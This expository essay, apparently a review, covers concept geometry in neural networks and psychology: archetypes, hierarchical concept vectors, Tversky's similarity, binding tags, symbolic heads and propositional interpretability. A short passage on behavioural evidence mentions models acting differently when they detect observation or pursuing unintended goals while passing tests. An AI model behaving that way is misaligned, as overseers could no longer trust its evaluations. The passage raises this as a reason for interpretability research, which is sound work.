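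$$x = \sum_{i \in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1,$$

where $S$ is the set of active groups, $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of group $i$ and $z_{ij}$ is its weight.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. One group contains the archetypes "cat" at $(0,0)$ and "rabbit" at $(4,0)$, and another contains "left" at $(0,0)$ and "right" at $(0,2)$. A patch that is three quarters rabbit and halfway across the image has the activation $(3,0) + (0,1) = (3,1)$. The possible activations fill a rectangle, which is the Minkowski sum of the two line segments. Unlike a direction, the segment from "cat" to "rabbit" has an end, so steering towards "rabbit" should work until the activation reaches that archetype. Pushing further should produce activations unlike any the model normally has. This might explain why steering too hard often fails, although other explanations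 are possible.

The hypothesis also has support from the architecture. An attention head gives each token a weight $\alpha_i$, and these weights are positive and sum to 1. It uses them to average the tokens' "value" vectors $v_i$, so its output is always a convex mixture. The model then applies a matrix $W_O$ to each head's output and adds the results:

$$y = \sum_h \sum_i \alpha_{h,i}\, W_O^{(h)} v_{h,i}.$$

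This is a sum of convex mixtures, with one group per head.

The algebra is correct, but it doesn't establish the full hypothesis. The value vectors come from the image the model is processing, so the corners of the shape change from image to image, while the hypothesis requires fixed archetypes, such as a "rabbit" that many images share. The formula also covers only what attention adds to the residual stream, not what the MLPs add or what was already there.

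Fel and colleagues rightly call their empirical evidence preliminary. They found that a straight line between the activations of two tokens soon moves away from all real activations, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to them. The second result is unsurprising because the path steps from one real token to the next. The straight-line result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis because a Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits only if different tokens use different groups of archetypes or if real images leave much of the shape empty.

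In another test, ten archetypes per image reconstructed the tokens about as well as the sparse autoencoder did. That is impressive for so few points, though each set of archetypes only had to describe one image, while the autoencoder's features had to describe all of them. The weights on the archetypes also fell into blocks, with some archetypes tending to occur together, as expected if they belonged to groups.

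Even if the hypothesis is true, one layer's activations may not reveal the groups. A regular hexagon, for example, is the Minkowski sum of three line segments, but also of two triangles. Someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether the model had three concepts with two archetypes each or two concepts with three each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to tell which is right. It is also unclear how far this extends beyond DINOv2, whose training compares images with 128,000 learned prototypes and so encourages mixtures of landmarks.

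### Archetypes and prototypes

Fel and colleagues identify their archetypes with Gärdenfors's prototypes, which they describe as focal and often extreme points. That description fits some colours, since people's best examples of red are highly saturated and lie near the edge of the range of visible colours. But in much of the psychology literature, prototypes are central points. Gärdenfors himself noted that convex regions suit prototype theory because some points in a region are more central than others. He also showed how to build the regions by assigning each point to its nearest prototype.

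If birds differed only in size, from 1 to 9, their average would be 5. The archetypes would be the birds at 1 and 9, and the average bird would be an equal mixture of them. A prototype theorist would expect people to rate the bird at 5 as the most typical. If archetypes were prototypes, people would rate the smallest and largest birds as the most typical instead.

The conflict is smaller if the archetype and the prototype belong to different levels of category. A "rabbit" archetype is an extreme point among animals, but it may be close to the average rabbit. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) mentions earlier theoretical work on networks trained to classify images. The last layer of these networks moves each category towards one corner of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions. When all rabbits end up at the same corner,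 the average rabbit and the extreme rabbit coincide. DINOv2 was trained without category labels, so one would have to check whether its "rabbit" archetype is close to its average rabbit.

Psychologists also have evidence that people use extreme examples to represent categories. Some of it comes from Barsalou's work on ideals, and in 1996 Robert Goldstone found that people who learn two categories in contrast to each other rely more on caricatures, which exaggerate the differences between them. Researchers could therefore compare human typicality ratings of photographs with each photograph's closeness, in the model, to the category's average and to its archetype. Which measure matches the ratings better may well vary between categories.

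### Hierarchies as right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed mathematical version of the linear hypothesis for categories. It studies the last step of a language model, where the score of each possible next token $y$ is the inner product of a context vector $\ell$ and a token vector $g(y)$. A vector $\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}$ represents "animal" if adding it to the context vector makes animal words more likely without changing anything else, including the relative probabilities of different animals.

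Under this definition, every animal word must have exactly the same product with the animal vector. Adding $\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}$ raises the score of each token $y$ by $\bar\ell_{\text{animal}}^\top g(y)$, so if "dog" gained more than "eagle", adding the vector would also make "dog" more likely relative to "eagle", which would violate the definition. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a product of zero. A "bird" vector that met the definition exactly would likewise make the penguin as much a bird as the robin. This is the classical view of categories, which conflicted with Rosch's typicality ratings, though the model could still store typicality in other directions.

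The same reasoning gives a geometry for hierarchies. The vector for "mammal" should contain the whole vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it:

$$\bar\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \bar\ell_{\text{animal}}).$$

If "animal" is $(2,0)$, then "mammal" could be $(2,1)$ and "bird" $(2,-1)$. Moving from mammal to bird changes only the second number, so the strength of "animal" stays the same. Alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma and Llama 3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a hierarchical database of word meanings. In a conference talk on the work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) compared the cosine similarities of the concept vectors with the distances between concepts in WordNet, using shuffled vectors as a control.

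*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises the serious objection that the right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere in high-dimensional spaces, including where no such hierarchy exists. For example, if four animal words have the unrelated vectors $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$ and so on, and the first two are labelled mammals, the average of all four is $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ and the average of the mammals is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0)$. The difference, $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,-\tfrac14)$, is at right angles to the animal average, and it would be whichever two words were labelled mammals. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than plain averages, but any method that builds a category's vector from its words risks the same effect.

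A poor control can hide the problem. If researchers replace "animal" with a random vector $r$, they will find that $r$ is not at right angles to $\bar\ell_{\text{mammal}} - r$. Lee and colleagues explain that unrelated vectors in many dimensions have a dot product close to zero, so the dot product here is roughly $-\|r\|^2$, which is not zero. A better control would keep the nesting but shuffle the words, so that an invented "mammal" category still lies inside an invented "animal" category. The theory also applies only to the last layer, whereas probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers.

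### Tversky's objection to distances

All the geometries so far make it natural to treat similarity as closeness, which interpretability researchers usually measure with cosine similarity. The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this idea in his 1977 paper "Features of Similarity". Distances are symmetric, but human judgements of similarity need not be. Nearly all of Tversky's participants preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea". He also had separate groups rate the similarity of pairs of countries in opposite orders. People gave higher ratings on average when the more prominent country came second, as the standard of comparison.

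Distances also obey the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from A to C cannot exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Tversky's counterexample, from the Cold War, was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography and Cuba is similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The example suggests a violation but doesn't prove one, because people rate similarity on a scale with no fixed zero, and adding a large enough constant to every distance always restores the inequality. Tversky and Itamar Gati designed stricter tests in 1982 and found violations.

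Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how much a set of features matters, then

$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

Features that two items share increase their similarity, and features that only one of them has reduce it. In the statement "$a$ is similar to $b$", people focus on $a$, so its distinctive features count more than those of $b$, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$.

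Suppose a person knows four features of North Korea and ten of China, and three are shared. Let $f$ count features, with $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. North Korea's similarity to China is $3 - 0.5 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 7 = 1.8$. China's similarity to North Korea is $3 - 0.5 \times 7 - 0.1 \times 1 = -0.6$. Writing the same features as vectors of ones and zeros gives a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{4 \times 10} \approx 0.47$ in both directions.

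Cosine similarity handles the Jamaica example better. With Jamaica at $(1,0)$, Cuba at $(1,1)$ and Russia at $(0,1)$, Cuba has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the other two countries, while Jamaica and Russia have a cosine of 0 with each other. But angles obey the triangle inequality, which limits how dissimilar Jamaica and Russia can be when both are very similar to Cuba. If Cuba had a cosine of 0.9 with both, their cosine with each other would be at least 0.62.

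### Biases, attention weights and queries

Defenders of geometric models replied that judgements depend on more than distance. Eric Holman in 1979 and Robert Nosofsky in 1991 kept a symmetric similarity and added a bias for each item, which might reflect how prominent the item is. In the example above, adding a bias of 0.3 when China is the standard of comparison gives 0.77, and adding 0.1 when North Korea is the standard gives 0.57.

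This reply is stronger than it looks, because Tversky's formula often amounts to the same thing. If $f$ simply adds up features, the difference between the two directions is

$$s(a,b) - s(b,a) = (\alpha - \beta)\,[f(B) - f(A)].$$

In the example, this is $0.4 \times (10 - 4) = 2.4$, the gap between 1.8 and −0.6. The asymmetry depends on a single number for each country, and a bias is also a single number for each country. So the asymmetry alone doesn't show that people compare lists of features rather than points in a space.

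Geometric theorists explain violations of the triangle inequality with attention weights. They propose that people stretch the dimensions that matter for a comparison and shrink the others. Geography would get a large weight when people compare Jamaica with Cuba, and politics when they compare Cuba with Russia. Distances within each weighted space obey the inequality, but the three judgements together do not, because they come from different spaces. Gärdenfors's theory also allows such weights. If theorists choose the weights after seeing the answers, the model can fit almost anything, so the weights are informative only if researchers can predict them from the task or measure them separately.

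Transformers have an asymmetric comparison built in. An attention head multiplies the query of one token by the key of another, which gives the score $h_a^\top M h_b$ with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, and nothing forces $M$ to be symmetric. If $h_a = (1,0)$, $h_b = (0,1)$ and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the score from $a$ to $b$ is 2 and the score from $b$ to $a$ is 0, while their cosine is 0 both ways. Tversky's objection therefore applies to researchers who use cosine similarity as a model of human judgement, not to what a transformer can compute.

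An attention score is not a similarity judgement, however, since a head may connect a verb to its subject without treating them as alike. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show that researchers who study these comparisons cannot rely on cosines between queries either. For example, the queries $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Tripling the first number of every query and dividing the first number of every key by three leaves all the attention scores, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged. But the two queries become $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0.8.

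Researchers could test for human-like asymmetry more directly by asking a model to rate Tversky's pairs of countries in both orders. If order affected the model's ratings as it affects people's, researchers could look for an internal measure of each country's prominence, change it, and see whether the difference between the ratings also changes.

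## Binding and propositional structure in model representations

The binding problem is the question of how a mind or a network keeps track of which features belong together. A person who sees a red square and a blue circle knows which color goes with which shape. A list of active features doesn't capture this, because a blue square and a red circle have the same four features. Adding the features' vectors doesn't capture it either, because red + square + blue + circle gives the same sum for both scenes.

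People sometimes bind features to the wrong objects. In experiments that the psychologist Anne Treisman published with Hilary Schmidt in 1982, participants briefly saw a row of coloured letters with a black digit at each end. They had to report the digits first, which kept them from attending closely to the letters. They often combined one letter's shape with another's colour, for example reporting a red X when the X was blue and the T next to it was red. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions. Participants reported colours and letters that weren't in the display much less often, so guessing can't explain most of these errors.

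In Treisman's theory, the visual system registers colours and shapes separately, and attention to a location binds the features there. She and her colleagues later studied a man with damage to both parietal lobes, which help direct spatial attention. He made illusory conjunctions even when he could look at a display for several seconds.

### Structured symbols and tensor products

Language poses the same problem, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" contain the same words. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used such pairs to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can understand one of these sentences can understand the other, a property they called systematicity. This is easy to explain if thoughts are built like sentences, because a mind with symbols for dogs, cats and chasing, and rules for combining them, can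 form both thoughts. By applying the rules repeatedly, it can also form endlessly many new ones. The networks of the time had no such symbols or rules, so a network could in principle learn the first sentence and fail on the second.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if a network has no structured representations, any systematicity it shows is an accident of its training. If it does have them, they argued, it merely implements a symbol system, and psychologists should study the symbols. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics mostly replied that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or that people are less systematic.

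Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, gave the best-known reply of the first kind in 1990. He represented each pairing by a tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose red is $(1,0)$, blue is $(0,1)$, square is $(1,1)$ and circle is $(1,-1)$. Then the red square and the blue circle are

$$\text{red}\otimes\text{square} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{blue}\otimes\text{circle} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

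and the whole scene is their sum,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A blue square and a red circle would give a different matrix from $M$, with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. Multiplying $M$ by the vector for "square" gives the square's colour as $(2,0)$, which is twice red. Multiplying $M$ by the vector for "circle" gives $(0,2)$, which is twice blue.

The answers are exact only because the two shape vectors are at right angles. If circle were $(1,0)$ instead, the same question about the square would return $(2,1)$, mostly red with some blue. Tensor products are also large. Binding two vectors of 1,000 numbers each produces a million numbers, and placing the result inside a larger structure multiplies the size again.

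Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a written sentence are on the page and can have effects, whereas "red" and "square" exist only in a theorist's description of $M$. This was hard to test at the time. In a language model, researchers can change the part of an activation that supposedly binds two items and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Binding tags in language models

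In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave an early Llama model with 30 billion parameters short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked the model where Alice or Bob lived. They proposed that the model marks each person and their country with a shared tag, which they call a binding ID, and answers a question about Bob by finding the country with Bob's tag.

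On their account, the model simply adds the tag to the activation for the word:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is a person, $a$ is a country and $k$ is the number of the pair. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging activations over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They added this difference to the first country's activations and subtracted it from the second's. If the tags bind people to countries, the model should now pair Alice with Thailand. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

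| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The double swap is the most convincing result because the second swap cancelled the first. If the changes had merely damaged the activations, two swaps should have done more harm than one.

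The tags also carry over between tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, erasing the tags reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and restoring them raised it to 0.88. Tags taken from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71, but tags from a task with short biographies raised it to only 0.47. The smallest models lacked this mechanism, and the large one used a different mechanism in a question-answering task.

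Adding a tag is enough to bind Alice to France because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token. The tag for Alice is stored at "Alice" and the matching tag at "France", and attention can compare them. If the model instead added all the token vectors into one, swapping the countries would leave the total unchanged, and the binding information would be lost, as in the red square example. Smolensky's networks had to hold a structure in one set of units, a constraint that a transformer largely avoids by using many positions.

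Feng and Steinhardt cite a 1996 review by Treisman for the binding problem, but they didn't adopt her experimental design. They measure accuracy only over the countries mentioned in the text, so every error counts as a swap. Treisman's argument depended on comparing swaps with reports of things that were not present. Letting the model name any country would allow the same comparison.

### Three ways to retrieve a bound item

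Later research studied texts with more than two or three pairs. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a part of activation space that encodes the order in which items appear, and intervening on it changed which items the model treated as bound. This suggested that a model answers "What does Ann love?" by identifying which clause mentions Ann and then retrieving the food from that clause.

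Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, show that position only partly explains how models retrieve bound information. Their experiment uses two texts. In the first, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. They copied the activation at the last token of the second text into the run on the first, just before the model retrieved the answer.

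Without the copied activation, the model answers "tea". If the activation contains a position, it points to the second clause, and the answer should become "jam". If it contains the name in the question, it points to Ann, who loves ale in the first text, so the answer should become "ale". If it contains a direct pointer to the food, the answer should become "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and found all three in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

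With 20 clauses, position controlled the answers at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of them in the middle. The positional signal was blurred there, and many answers came from neighbouring clauses. The other two signals were sharp, and their importance depended on word order. When the question is "Who loves pie?", the answer, "Ann", comes before "pie" in the clause. A transformer's tokens can only use information from earlier tokens, so "Ann" can't contain a record of "pie", and the model relies more on the reflexive pointer.

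An activation that seems to hold a pointer to "pie" might instead hold the answer "pie", already retrieved. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the first. Copying the activation from the second text to the first did not make the model say "cod", although copying it from one layer later did. The earlier activation evidently held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the first text.

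They then predicted the model's answers with a formula that gives each clause $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R].$$

The first term is a bell curve around the clause $i_P$ that the positional signal points to, and its width $\sigma$ varies along the list. The other terms add weight only to the clauses $i_L$ and $i_R$ that the lexical and reflexive signals point to. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula scored 0.95 on average for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. A version that put all the weight on clause $i_P$ scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every clause as equally likely.

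The 0.44 understates how useful position is. The bell curve without the other two mechanisms scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing the positional signal to be imprecise.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the weakness in the middle with the human tendency to favour the first and last items of a series. One of the two human studies they cite concerns the order of persuasive speeches, which has little to do with binding. Illusory conjunctions would be a closer comparison, but the paper doesn't cite Treisman's work on them. In 1989 Asher Cohen and Richard Ivry found that people are more likely to miscombine features when the items are close together outside the focus of attention. The model also tends to confuse neighbours, though in a list of clauses rather than in space, and the causes may be quite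 different.

### Abstract rules over arbitrary words

Binding lets a model recover who loves what. Symbols should also allow rules that apply to any item. In a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-old infants heard sequences with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". They later paid more attention to new syllables in the pattern ABB than in the familiar ABA pattern. Marcus took this as evidence that infants learn rules over variables. James McClelland and David Plaut replied that the infants might have responded this way just by noticing which positions sound the same.

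*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B on a version of this task. The prompt gave two examples of a pattern made of random words, and the model had to complete a third. It was correct 95 per cent of the time. This is harder than the infants' task because the model has to produce the missing word rather than just react to an unfamiliar pattern.

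They propose that three groups of attention heads do the work:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, detect which words in an example are the same and mark each word with its role, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict the role that comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

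Yang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate a word's role from the word itself. For example, one prompt might contain "cup moon cup", "tree bell tree" and "leaf sock", and another "moon cup cup", "bell tree tree" and "sock leaf". Both should continue with "leaf". The third word of each complete example is the same in both prompts, but it has role A in the first and role B in the second. The researchers copied the outputs of individual heads from the second prompt into the first. Copying a head that carried only the word, or only the answer, would change nothing. Copying a head that carried the role should push the model towards "sock", which is the correct answer to neither prompt. Some early and middle heads had this effect, and a different set of later heads carried the word itself.

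When Yang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost every head was gone. Random heads would have been a stricter control, because the lowest-scoring heads were the least likely to matter. Yang and colleagues also call the heads "sufficient" because copying the heads' outputs changes the answer as predicted. They did not test whether these heads could do the task with all the others disabled, which is the stricter meaning Barez and colleagues give the word.

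The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the ordinary induction heads that continue "Durs" with "ley" (the scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13). They overlap heavily (a correlation of 0.82) with heads that produce function vectors, which are activations that carry a task the model has picked up from examples. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) found symbol abstraction heads in transformers trained from scratch on such a task, so these heads can develop without training on ordinary text.

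The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same. People show a similar pattern, though nobody has established that the cause is the same. In the early 1970s, psychologists found that people did better on Peter Wason's test of conditional rules when the rule was about something familiar, such as travel or post, than when it was about letters and numbers.

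### Whether the results support symbols

Yang and colleagues think their result partly vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn. Abstract reasoning seems to need some form of symbol processing, although a network can learn this without having it built in. Griffiths and colleagues, including Taylor Webb from the same team as Yang, emphasize a different point.

People combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce new sentences and learn rules from a few examples. These abilities once seemed to require symbols, but neural networks now have all of them to some degree. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks trained on many small learning problems, a method called meta-learning, can learn new rules from a handful of examples. So these abilities alone no longer show that people use symbols internally.

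Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols at Marr's computational level, which describes the problem a system solves. Neural networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic systems, and they succeed partly by approximating those systems. At the algorithmic level, Griffiths and colleagues think networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds approximate symbols. Networks still fall short in places, for example when image generators attach a property to the wrong object.

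This is a good argument against inferring inner symbols from behaviour, but it does not resolve Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, which concerns algorithms. A network that behaves systematically might do so by implementing symbols, and Griffiths and colleagues agree that researchers have to look inside the network to find out.

The binding tags partly fit the second horn of the dilemma. They work with different names and in different tasks, and changing them changes the model's answer. Fodor and McLaughlin said vector constituents lacked this kind of causal role. But the tags are less precise than pointers in a computer program, each of which refers to exactly one address. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model confuses tags that lie close together, and the positional signal spreads to neighbouring clauses. A defender of symbols can treat this imprecision as noise in the implementation. Griffiths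 and colleagues would answer that people are noisy too, and often let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgements of logical validity.

The experiments also did not test sentences like the ones that started the argument. A shared tag is enough to represent that Alice lives in France, because only Alice can be the resident. But in "dogs chase cats", the two nouns would share a tag whichever animal was chasing, so the model must also represent their roles. Thoughts can also contain other thoughts, as in "Ann thinks that dogs chase cats". Neither the binding experiments nor the ABA task tested such nested structures.

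### Propositional interpretability

Safety researchers have a practical reason to care about structure. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Adding "not" to the list of concepts separates these two cases, but it doesn't work in general. "Ann is angry and Bob is not" and "Bob is angry and Ann is not" contain the same concepts, so telling them apart requires knowing which concepts go together, as with the red square and blue circle.

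The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "conceptual interpretability" to mean the search for concepts that are active in a system. Propositional interpretability is the search for whole propositions, which can be true or false, and for the system's attitude to each. The attitude matters as much as the proposition, because a system that believes that a bank often refuses loans to some group is very different from one whose goal is for the bank to do so.

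Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, the judgement that a particular queen move has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the new goal of making that move, and then the move. A system may have infinitely many beliefs, since anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. He therefore suggests logging only those that are active or important.

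No current method comes close to producing an open-ended log of the propositions a model represents. Sparse autoencoders suit this task because nobody has to choose the features in advance. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with only around 100 active at a time. But no sparse autoencoder could have a feature for every proposition, and some features don't represent concepts at all. A "sycophancy" feature may be active because the model is flattering someone, even if the model isn't representing the idea of flattery. Probes can detect propositions, such as whether there is a black piece on a given square in Othello, but researchers must choose each proposition and know when it is true.

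Causal tracing locates a fact by restoring activations in a corrupted run until the model gives the right answer again. Researchers have used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see it. Yet it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name. A model that had learned the whole proposition should be able to state it in both directions, so this is a failure of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Models that write out their reasoning produce propositions directly, but the written reasons often don't match what led to the answer.

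The most promising start builds on binding. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then used the binding tags to match each name to its country. This produces a list of propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method covers only simple texts and only what the model represents as true in them, and nobody has an equivalent probe for goals.

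Chalmers responds to the objection that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs, by saying that researchers can use a less demanding notion. A thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature without having a mind, and goals and representations in this sense may be enough for predicting what a system will do.

### The case for behavioural evidence

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can identify beliefs, desires or intentions from internal states in this way. Their best example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide what she says and have to be fairly consistent with her other commitments. But belief should follow the evidence wherever she is,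 while acceptance depends on the situation and what is at stake. A probe that separates true statements from false ones in a single setting can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

A probe trained to detect truth may be responding to something else. Early probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones. Later work found one direction that generalises better and another that depends on whether the statement is negated. A probe could also respond to what experts widely believe, which would match most of the same labels. Klein's probes for restaurant service had the same weakness when they responded to the food.

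Intentions raise similar difficulties. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, its activations can contain both a planned final word and an alternative, and both influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took the alternative's influence as a sign that the plan lacks the commitment of a human intention. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a backup plan in mind and arrange their first plan so that they can switch. To tell which description fits, researchers would have to see what the model does when circumstances change.

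Friedman and Duede borrow the general point from a 2017 critique of neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues, which used the example of weakly electric fish that sense objects through distortions in their own electric field. Scientists had studied these fish by applying signals to the whole body, which resemble communication from other fish. When they later watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey affect only a small area. They then applied signals to a small area and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers to begin in the same way with language models, by varying the prompts, tools, conversation history and training and observing what changes.

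The objection works against inferring a belief from one probe in one setting. It is weaker against propositional interpretability as a whole, because researchers can take internal measurements in many settings. They could give a model a claim, separately vary the evidence for it and the consequences of being wrong, and record both the model's answers and where its activations fall along a "truth" direction. If the internal state changed with the evidence but not with the consequences, that would favour belief over acceptance. Friedman and Duede allow that internal methods may yield important results, but they don't expect those results to provide the largest part of the account.

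Friedman and Duede acknowledge that behavioural tests also have a weakness, since a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability, if researchers could trust it, would be a richer way to evaluate models than benchmark scores, because the reason for a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour. Two models could give identical answers in every test, one because it has the goal its developers intended and the other because it represents the situation as a test. Telling them apart would require a method that recovers the goal itself, which a list of active concepts does not provide.

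## The semantic hub in brains and in multilingual models

People can recognise a violin by its name, its shape or its sound, and any one of these brings the others to mind. Psychologists call this general knowledge of things and words semantic memory. Different parts of the brain handle sights, sounds and movements, so a theory of semantic memory has to explain how the brain combines information about violins.

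Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set out the hub-and-spoke model in a 2007 review. The spokes are brain regions that each hold one kind of information, such as what things look like or how people handle them. The hub, in the anterior temporal lobes (the front part of the temporal lobe on each side of the brain), combines information from all the spokes. A hub is useful because things with similar meanings may share little that any one sense can detect. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* gives the example of a pear, which is closer in shape to a lightbulb than to an orange.

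### Evidence from semantic dementia

The main evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which the anterior temporal lobes gradually waste away. In 1975 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described three patients, probably with this disease, who were losing their knowledge of objects and words. *Understanding the mind-brain relationship through focal neurodegenerative pathology* recounts that their memory for events and other aspects of their language were preserved. Patients with semantic dementia may be unable to name an orange, and may also not know to peel it before eating it.

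Semantic dementia affects all kinds of information about what things are like, which suggests that the damaged region serves them all. If the brain stored meaning only in the spokes, damage in one place should remove one kind of information, such as how things look, and leave the rest.

According to *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025), patients also make errors in a characteristic order, first confusing things within a category and only later confusing things from different categories. They come to use the name of a category's most typical member for all its members, so a patient might call both a horse and a goat "dog".

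Rogers and colleagues used a small neural network to show how a hub could arise. The network received one kind of information about an object, such as the outline of an elephant, and had to produce the other kinds through a shared layer. *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* explains that this layer learned representations that were not tied to any one sense. For a long time, brain scans provided little support for the theory, largely because standard fMRI loses signal in the anterior temporal lobes. *Mapping Contributions of the Anterior Temporal Semantic Hub* reports that scans adapted to the region have since detected activity there in response to pictures, sounds and words.

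### The dispute over a single hub

Researchers still disagree about whether the region is one hub. Patients with mostly left-sided damage seem to have more trouble with words, and patients with mostly right-sided damage more trouble with non-verbal meaning, so there may be two systems. This is hard to settle with patients because the disease soon spreads to both sides. The review *Unifying Divergent Conceptions in Nonfluent/Agrammatic and Semantic Primary Progressive Aphasia* reports that brain scans and magnetic stimulation of healthy people suggest both sides handle both kinds of meaning, with some specialisation.

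Many researchers now favour a graded hub. *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Models of the Anterior Temporal Lobe* describes a version in which visual and auditory information enter the region by different routes and mix gradually, most completely towards the front.

Other researchers question where the hub is or whether one is needed. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* links patients' problems with naming and understanding words to shrinkage of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Some theorists think that concepts arise from the sensory and motor regions working together. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia* raises the possibility that the anterior temporal lobe binds only the sensory features of concrete things, in which case other regions would handle the meaning of abstract words like "justice".

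### Testing for a hub in language models

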